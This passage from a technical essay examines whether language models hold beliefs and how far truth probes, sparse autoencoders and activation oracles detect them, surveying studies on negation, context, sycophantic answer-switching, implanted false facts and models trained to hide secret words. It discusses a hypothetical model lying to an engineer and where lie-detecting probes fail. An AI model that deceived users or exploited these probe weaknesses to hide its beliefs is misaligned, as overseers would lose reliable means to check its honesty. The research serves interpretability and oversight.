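Some of their prompts told the model to recommend a test if the chance of disease was above a certain threshold. Others said that missing a case was r times as bad as testing a healthy patient. A third kind offered a bet that gained r points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance of disease is p should take the bet if rp − (1 − p) is positive, that is, if p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Setting r to 2, 4, 9 and 19 gave the second and third kinds of prompt the same thresholds as the first,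 about 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

A model with a degree of belief of 25% should therefore say yes at the three lower thresholds and no at 33% for all three kinds of prompt. The three kinds of prompt and four thresholds make 12 yes-or-no decisions, which allow 4,096 patterns of answers. If the model follows its instructions exactly, only five of those patterns are consistent with its having a single degree of belief, so the claim that it has one is far from trivial.

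Real answers are noisier, so Smolin and Wilder let the probability of a yes rise gradually with z:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}\mid z)=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{logit}(z),\qquad \beta>0$$

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). α and β can differ between prompts, but β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The researchers point out that without such limits, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, 0.1011 could record the answers "yes, no, yes, yes". They also tried a two-number version and a more flexible curve, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

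In a stricter test, they fitted a shared formula on two of their three domains and applied it to the third. In the other two domains, models judged which player was the werewolf in a party game and predicted the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the formula still separated yes from no almost perfectly and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the answers. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all their other answers. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

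These results weaken Herrmann and Levinstein's case against behavioural methods. The points in the bets were imaginary, but capable models acted on them consistently. The study doesn't show that the models cared about the points, but it didn't need to, because the prompts told them what to aim for.

It is less clear what has the beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before asking for a probability, and about half of the variation in the answers to each case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. Some of the belief therefore seems to belong to a particular conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Lewis ran into a related problem with Karl. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he says that he had stated the original problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind. With a language model, we would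 first have to decide whether the relevant kind consists of models, conversations or characters that a model plays.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could also accept every prediction and still deny that the models have beliefs. And z may not measure quite what its name suggests, because a model's answers could fit the same formula if it estimated what a typical doctor would conclude and acted on that.

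### More than one best interpretation

Interpretationists must allow that two interpretations could be equally good. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy that W. V. O. Quine and Davidson defended means that there can never be a unique correct account of what someone means and believes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses this to argue against Chalmers. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts to log, and the log will partly reflect the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

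Lewis was confident that such constraints exist. He thought that if someone proved two quite different interpretations of Karl were both perfect, this would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. This is more a statement of faith than an argument. Naturalness, the constraint he added later, doesn't settle the cases that matter most for probes.

Davidson was more relaxed about indeterminacy and compared rival interpretations to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which use different numbers to record the same facts. Smith and colleagues likewise accept that some indeterminacy will remain. If someone has left a keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, but we can still predict that they will go home to look for it.

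That kind of indeterminacy is harmless, but the trade-off between beliefs and desires in Karl's case isn't. Suppose a model tells an engineer that an unsafe bridge is safe. It may believe that the bridge is safe and want to help, or believe that it is unsafe and want to mislead. Both interpretations make the statement rational, and a lie detector has to tell them apart. With animals, we can often assume a desire for food or safety and infer beliefs from what they do. Smith and colleagues point out that we know much less about what language models want, if they want anything, and that a model in an ordinary conversation does little besides talk. Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by stating the goal in the prompt, but that works only if the model adopts the goal, and a model that was lying to the engineer would be pursuing a different one.

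## Do truth probes find truth, or something that goes with it?

Several descriptions usually fit a truth probe's training labels, and the views differ first on what could decide between them. If a simple decoder that generalises is enough, researchers can decide by testing the probe on statements that the descriptions would label differently. The other views require more than passing this test, but they also reject a probe that fails it.

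Suppose we train a probe only on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia". The labels could mark whether the statement is true, or whether the city it names is in the country it names. These two descriptions agree on every affirmative statement but disagree on every negated one.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 3 if the city is in the country the statement names and −3 if it isn't.

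| Statement | Used in training | h | w·h, with w = (1, 3) | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | yes | (1, 3) | 10 | true |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | yes | (−1, −3) | −10 | false |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | no | (1, −3) | −8 | false |
| Paris is not in France (false) | no | (−1, 3) | 8 | true |

If the weights start at zero, training moves them along the direction (1, 3), because both training activations lie on that line. The probe then gives the second number more weight and gets both negations wrong, even though the network represents truth perfectly in the first. If the first number is instead ±3 and the second ±1, the same training produces a probe that gets all four statements right. So a probe that fails on negations hasn't isolated truth, but the network may still represent it.

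### Training with labels and without

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained their classifier on activations from OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model, using labelled statements that were nearly all affirmative. Another drawback of labels is that researchers can supply them only for questions they can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a method that needs no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

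Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe reads the activation at the end of each text and outputs a probability that the answer is right, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". To stop the probe from simply reading the last word, the researchers first subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train the probe to minimise

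$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
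| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe's line means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever labelling made it more accurate.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which is some evidence that it wasn't just detecting the model's upcoming answer.

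### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their rebuilt version of Azaria and Mitchell's probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For a second test, they added the affirmative versions of these statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies.

| Layer of LLaMA 30b | Science facts | Negated science facts | Negated facts, after the extra training |
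|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that tracked only whether the subject and the rest of the sentence belong together would misclassify a negation whenever it classified the original correctly, so its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 18%. The real probes scored higher than this but below chance, so they were probably tracking a mixture of truth and this association. The extra training helped much less than one would expect if truth had been easy to find in those layers.

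Contrast-consistent search failed in the same way, although its loss function is built around negation. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) report in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that Levinstein and Herrmann found this failure even when the training data included negated statements.

### Every yes-or-no feature is consistent

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies the consistency conditions proposed by Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would satisfy them.

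The proof starts with any feature h, such as "mentions an animal", that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h. A second theorem shows that a probe with any other loss can be transformed into one that has the same loss and gives any chosen answers, after a small correction to make the loss symmetric.

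Coherence is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief, and on its own it evidently excludes very little. But the theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute h, or that training would find h. Cover's counting result suggests that a linear probe can often compute h when there are fewer texts than dimensions. We need experiments to learn what training finds.

Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on film reviews using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and trained probes to judge whether the review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word 100% of the time. Two standard methods for finding groups in data that don't use consistency also found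 the word.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion regardless of the review. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned to predict her opinion on the texts those views applied to.

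These results undermine the idea that consistency picks out truth. The method finds whatever varies most between the two versions of a text, which was truth in Burns and colleagues' data because nothing else was more prominent. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied the method more narrowly, to pairs of harmful and harmless statements in 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in the models that had separated the pairs well, so those scores had depended on the negation and not just on an extra word. But the labels don't separate truth from social acceptability, since a harmless statement such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" is both true and socially acceptable, and its harmful counterpart is neither.

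### Likely text and true text

Language models learn to predict text, so the most obvious thing a truth probe might detect by mistake is how probable a sentence is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets to separate truth from probability. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions of the first two. For LLaMA-2-70B, a statement's probability and its truth had a correlation of 0.85 for the city statements but −0.63 for their negations. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which would make the statement false. They also collected 10,000 pieces of text that weren't statements of fact and ended in either a very likely or a less likely word.

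Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge. Probes trained on both "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. The two subjects have little in common except that some statements are true and some are false, so this result is good evidence that these probes weren't using probability.

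Marks and Tegmark also moved activations along each probe's direction and measured whether this changed how the model labeled the Spanish statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones, or the reverse. They compared logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, with a simpler method that subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

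| Training data (LLaMA-2-13B) | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well but affected the model's answers very differently. In the last row, a direction the researchers found without using any true or false statements also changed the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on the affirmative Spanish statements, but they say they can't fully explain it. Their evidence against the "probable text" reading therefore comes from classification, and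 the interventions add less to it than one might have hoped.

### Where in the network truth separates from polarity

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation for the failures on negation that closely resembles the worked example. They described a two-dimensional subspace in which one direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other direction also separates true from false, but it does so in the opposite sense for negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can mix the two directions, while training on both kinds of statement tends to cancel the second.

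In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that what probes detect changes from layer to layer. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 affirmative statements about cities. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it ranks every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored almost 1 on other affirmative statements but about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way did well on both.

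At layer 7, the direction that flips with "not" accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

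Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last few layers of their model and still found inversions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares Llama models of increasing ability and proposes that the model matters more than the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, it found that truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes and less well to harder general-knowledge questions. Marks and Tegmark had earlier found a similar effect of model size. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", as though the model were recording which number came first, but in the 70B model they separated along the same direction.

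Probes trained on simple statements can still transfer poorly to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues tested, for example, statements about whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82 on new ones, so the information was present, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Probes trained on single sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 transferred very well to statements about cities (0.96 at layer 25) but badly to sums with two operations. Putting "Is the following correct?" in front of the simple factual statements also made the best probe direction almost perpendicular to the one without it.

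Work on other languages gives a more encouraging result, but for negation rather than truth. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) takes a direction for negation from English sentences and uses it to add or remove negation in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, with success rates of at least 85.6% in every model. If models share a representation of "not" across languages, they could also share one of "true", but the experiment doesn't test that.

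### What the surrounding text does to the probe

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a system that only predicts text could come to represent truth. In a very small model, a truth direction emerges if true statements tend to occur alongside other true ones, and false alongside false. The model first memorises individual facts, then over a longer period learns to separate true statements from false ones, which helps it predict what comes next. This suggests that a truth direction might partly track whether the current text is reliable, in which case it should be sensitive to context.

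Schouten and colleagues tested truth probes with pairs of sentences about a picture the model couldn't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". They used Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and four methods of finding a truth direction. A sensible reader who is told the first sentence should become more confident of the second, but an unrelated sentence or random characters shouldn't change that confidence. The probes' outputs changed after relevant sentences, but often after irrelevant ones too.

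In the same study, the researchers moved the activation for the first sentence along the truth direction, and the second sentence's position on that direction tended to shift accordingly. This result is more interesting than making a model say "False" instead of "True", because the model seems to be using one statement as a premise for another, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example.

A conversation can reverse which answers a truth direction marks as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions with both possible answers. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples, the false answers moved to the "factual" side. They then added opposite-day prompts to the training data and obtained a direction that these prompts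 no longer reversed.

They then replayed a conversation in which an AI system comes to describe itself as conscious. The new direction still classified basic science questions correctly, but its classifications of questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed. A conversation about the spiritual power of chakras had the same effect, and accuracy on the relevant questions fell from 77.8% to zero. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the classifications flipped back and forth depending on which one was speaking. They changed much less on related questions after two science-fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious. The effect was weaker in the 12B version of the model and barely present in the 4B version, so larger models don't solve this problem and may make it worse.

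Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and its beliefs didn't change. The argument between two speakers supports this view, because beliefs rarely change with every turn of a conversation. The chakras case is harder to interpret, because a model that takes earlier messages as evidence might have revised its view. Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt that seems to make a model lie may have changed what it believes. Whether the model was playing a role or had changed its beliefs, a direction that ranks an answer as factual at the start of a conversation and as false at the end isn't tracking the facts.

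### Lies that please the user

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction covers different kinds of truth. They used statements that were true by definition, empirically, logically, ethically, or within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This suggests that the direction doesn't quite represent "true", since the statement about Frodo isn't literally true.

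Two further datasets separated truth from what the user wanted. In the first, the model answered a science question, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. In the second, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expected falsehoods, so true statements were labelled as the lies. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these datasets, barely better than guessing.

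The labels were reversed for the second result, so a probe that detected literal truth would have scored close to 0, and one that detected what the user expected would have scored close to 1. The probes scored near 0.5, so under this prompt they detected neither.

Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the datasets, and it did well on every one. They take this to show that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that probes trained on only one kind of data don't find them. The probe did find something general. But true statements counted as lies in its training data whenever the user had asked for lies, so "true" is the wrong name for what it found, and "what an honest or cooperative speaker would say here" fits better.

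The model also does not appear to use the general direction when answering factual questions. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers pushed activations along each direction and measured the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones. On average, the narrow directions raised this preference slightly and the general one lowered it. In the 70B model, probes trained on ordinary truths were better at detecting answers changed to please the user before the model was trained as an assistant (0.74) than afterwards (0.62).

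### Facts that researchers have implanted

Most truth-probing experiments use statements that are true and that the model presumably believes, so they can't separate truth from belief. Researchers can separate them by making a model believe something false. The main method in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) was to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that take a false claim for granted, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. The researchers compared this with editing the weights directly and with stating the claim persuasively in the prompt.

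Researchers trained ordinary truth probes on general-knowledge questions and applied them to false claims implanted in a model by fine-tuning. The probes mostly labelled the false claims true and the real facts false, except for claims as implausible as an inverse cube law of gravity. A probe that measures belief rather than truth should give this result. But the probes gave much the same result for claims that were only in the prompt, so they did not detect a difference in how the models behaved. When the researchers told the model to rely on common sense, or had another model argue with it, the prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the fine-tuned model usually kept it.

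A stricter test looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in an 8B model and added 20 ordinary facts. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. They included implanted truths so that the probes couldn't succeed just by recognising implanted material. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

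When Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder, they found that some of its features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been using that difference. The researchers therefore resist concluding that the model secretly knew the other claims were false. So two kinds of linear probe that are both accurate on ordinary facts can disagree about an implanted one, and neither reliably shows whether the model believes it.

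Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim inside a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000. They also used a decoder called a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle-layer activation pushes the model towards, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. With false claims in the tag, these words appeared far more strongly than usual in the original model, but no more strongly than with true claims in the trained model.

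This is weak evidence of belief. The trained model backed down more easily when a user was sceptical than a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the claim. False statements in the prompt also still produced more of these words when they were outside the tag than when the same statements were inside it, which suggests that the model had partly learned how to treat the tag. Sutradhar and Roger warn that some of their further training rewarded the model for never mentioning the source of a claim, which makes the behavioural measures harder to trust.

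### The rivals still in play

A probe trained on varied data from the middle layers of a capable model detects more than the word "not", the topic or the probability of the sentence, provided the inputs are short factual statements with no surrounding text. Outside those conditions, at least four explanations besides truth remain for what a probe detects.

| Rival | Data that would separate it from "true" | Tests so far |
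|---|---|---|
| Widely believed | Misconceptions that the model can correct, and truths that most people reject | Only indirect ones, using sums and implanted facts |
| Plausible | Improbable truths and probable falsehoods | Marks and Tegmark; Slocum and colleagues |
| Asserted by this text | The same claim asserted, denied or absent, in texts that do and don't give evidence for it | Schouten and colleagues; Lampinen and colleagues; Slocum and colleagues |
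| What the prompter wants | True and false claims, each under prompts that ask for truth and prompts that ask for falsehood | Ying and colleagues; Lampinen and colleagues |

Of the properties a probe might track instead of truth, researchers have tested "widely believed" the least. Marks and Tegmark say that their statements are too uncontroversial to rule it out. The transfer from sums to cities helps a little. Hardly anyone has an opinion about 37 + 15 until they work it out, so the probe can't just be measuring how often people assert something. It could still be measuring what most people would say if asked. Implanted facts don't settle this either, because the synthetic documents present the false claim as common knowledge. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would use misconceptions that the model reliably rejects when asked for the truth and reliably reports when asked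 what most people think.

The case that truth probes detect plausibility rather than truth is weaker. Among Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, the true ones tend to be less probable than the false ones, and truth probes still tracked truth. But sentence probability is only one kind of plausibility. Slocum and colleagues found features for "normalness", which suggests that a probe could pass the negation test and still favour statements that sound ordinary. Researchers could check this by testing probes on strange true statements and ordinary false ones, matched for sentence probability.

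Researchers have tested whether probes track truth or "asserted by this text", and have often found the latter. But they haven't separated texts that should change a reader's mind from texts that shouldn't. A believer should react to a credible report, so some sensitivity to context counts in a probe's favour, while reactions to random characters or a change of speaker count against it. A better dataset would present the same claim in a news report, a joke, a novel and a known liar's testimony. Researchers could then compare the probe's response with how much the model relies on the claim afterwards.

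For lie detection, the most important rival to truth is "what the prompter wants", and ordinary truth probes did badly when Ying and colleagues tested them against it. Adding examples to the training data fixes the cases those examples cover, as it did for opposite day, but the direction that worked on opposite day still reversed in the conversation about consciousness. Researchers who train on such prompts also have to decide whether a false statement that the user asked for counts as honest, and the probe will learn that decision along with whatever it finds in the model.

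## Does the decoded content come from the network, the text or the decoder?

Suppose a decoder reads an activation for "Tripoli" and outputs "Libya". The network may have supplied the country, but the word "Tripoli" might be enough to identify it, or the decoder may have learned where Tripoli is during its own training. People who think a simple decoder that generalises is enough expect its simplicity to rule out these alternatives. Representationalists need the content to be in the network, whichever decoder found it. Interpretationists can be less strict about where the content comes from, as long as the output helps them predict what the network does.

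### Decoding from fixed word vectors

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based on the words it tends to appear near. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a phrase or a story, researchers average the vectors of its words, which discards their order. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran four cases from published studies that had decoded properties from language models, using these averages in place of the models' activations.

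| Case | What the decoder predicts | Measure | Static vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | coordinates of 39,585 places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Time | year of death of 37,539 historical figures | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain | whether a sentence describes pain | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Emotion | which of 12 emotions a story's character feels | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | no comparable score |

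R² is the share of the variation that the decoder predicts, so a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. AUC is the chance that the decoder ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The emotion case has no comparison score. The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used stories that another researcher had generated from the same instructions.

Those instructions banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms, which was meant to show that the decoder detected the emotion and not the word. But a story about a desperate man who has lost his job and faces arrest still contains many words that occur near "desperate" in other texts. The static vectors picked the right emotion for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Similarly, words can indicate longitude without stating it. Places further east have vectors closer to those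 of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. To see how much this mattered, Barenholtz used static vectors, one for each Wikipedia article, so each place or person had its own. The table covers only the items with such a vector.

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error | R² for year of death | Typical error |
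|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| One vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By R², the article vectors do about as well as Pythia on places and nearly as well as Llama on dates, but their typical error on places is more than three times Llama's. The comparison also favors them, because each vector is already matched to a particular Paris or Henry, while a language model has to work out which one the name refers to.

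Barenholtz also found that most of the models' extra accuracy comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A predictor given only each place's country would reach an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes had a correlation of 0.35 with the real ones, compared with 0.06 for one set of static vectors. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, every decoder did worse on that continent than simply guessing the average coordinates would have, which counts against the idea that the models contain a map.

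Barenholtz grants that this baseline can't account for some evidence. The language models separated pain from intense positive experiences, which the static vectors barely did (0.66 to 0.71). Averages also can't be tested on scenarios where one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same, and they provide no evidence about interventions such as those on Othello-GPT.

Barenholtz mentions truth probes but doesn't test any. The equivalent control would be to replace each statement's activation with the average of its word vectors and retrain the probe, keeping the same labels and held-out statements. For some datasets we can work out the result in advance: a linear probe on the averages can't get all four statements about Tripoli and Rome right, for the same reason that a probe on the words alone can't. The control would be more informative on statements like "The hyena has a freshwater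 habitat", where a word such as "freshwater" might be more common in the false ones.

Marks and Tegmark's best result, the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words, already passes this test. Swapping the two numbers in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" changes whether the comparison is true but not the average of its word vectors, so a probe trained on those averages couldn't have learned the difference.

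A tougher baseline would measure how close the subject's vector is to the vector for what the statement says about it. "Tripoli" is presumably closer to "Libya" than to "Italy". This baseline should do well on affirmative statements and get negated ones backwards, which is roughly what Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did.

### How sparse autoencoders get their features

A sparse autoencoder has no labels to learn from, so it might seem a safer way to find out what is in the network. It takes an activation h, computes a long list of unit activities f, and tries to rebuild h from the few units that remain active:

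$$f=\mathrm{TopK}(Wh+c),\qquad \hat h = b+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

TopK keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero. Each d_i is the direction that unit i contributes. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close as possible to h. Some versions penalise the total activity instead of fixing the number of active units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used 64 times as many units as there were numbers in the activation, which would be 262,144 units for an activation of 4,096 numbers, and let 32 be active at once.

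Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards units that people can understand. Researchers label the units afterwards by collecting the passages that activate each unit most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. To score a label, they show a language model passages with some words marked and ask it to judge from the label whether those words are the ones that activate the unit. A label can score well even if it describes something that merely accompanies what the unit responds to.

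Heap and colleagues ran the whole procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to nearly chance only when the researchers gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred, so that the network couldn't treat two occurrences alike.

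A random network still responds consistently to a word such as "serendipitous", so a unit can pick out that word and a label can describe the unit accurately. Heap and colleagues found that units from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. In the trained networks, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they stood for something more abstract. The usual score for labels doesn't measure this difference. Language may also be an unusually hard case, since Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which trained networks yielded much more meaningful features than random ones.

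Two training runs on the same network don't find the same features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 units on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared 30% of their features. An older design that penalises total activity was more stable than the TopK design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up activations, not a list of what the model really uses. So if one run has a unit for "claims the speaker rejects" and the next run doesn't, the first run is weak evidence that the model has such a category.

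These features also don't clearly help with ordinary probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* cites 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that probes built on sparse autoencoders don't consistently beat probes without them.

### Decoders that answer questions

An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its short prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder symbols and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, researchers scale one of the studied model's activations to the length of the oracle's own activation and add the two together.

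*Activation Oracles* describes training an oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the other model has followed a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that instruction. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The yes-or-no questions include "Is this statement true?", and the correct answers are based on the facts rather than on what the other model holds true. An oracle therefore has the same problem with its labels as truth probes do.

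The best evidence that oracles read something from the network comes from models trained to keep secrets. In one test, researchers fine-tuned 20 Gemma models to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle received activations from prompts that didn't contain the word and named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

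Other tests are much easier to pass without reading the network's knowledge. If the activations preserve the text, a decoder can recover the text and answer from that. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The paper's training improvements made oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

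Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with six kinds of factual question from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. One decoder, a forerunner of the oracles, had been trained on questions about activations. Another, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model with no such training. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without activations.

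| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

The activations added nothing to the average score. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were as accurate as the trained decoder's on most of the six kinds of question.

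Even so, the trained decoder may have used information from the network. A network and a decoder that both started as Llama 3 contain the same information about currencies, so we can't tell which one supplied the answer. To find out, we have to make their information differ, for example by training either one to place Tripoli in Tunisia.

| Network was taught | Decoder was taught | Answer if it comes from the network | Answer if it comes from the decoder |
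|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Libya | Libya | Libya |
| Tunisia | Libya | Tunisia | Libya |
| Libya | Tunisia | Libya | Tunisia |
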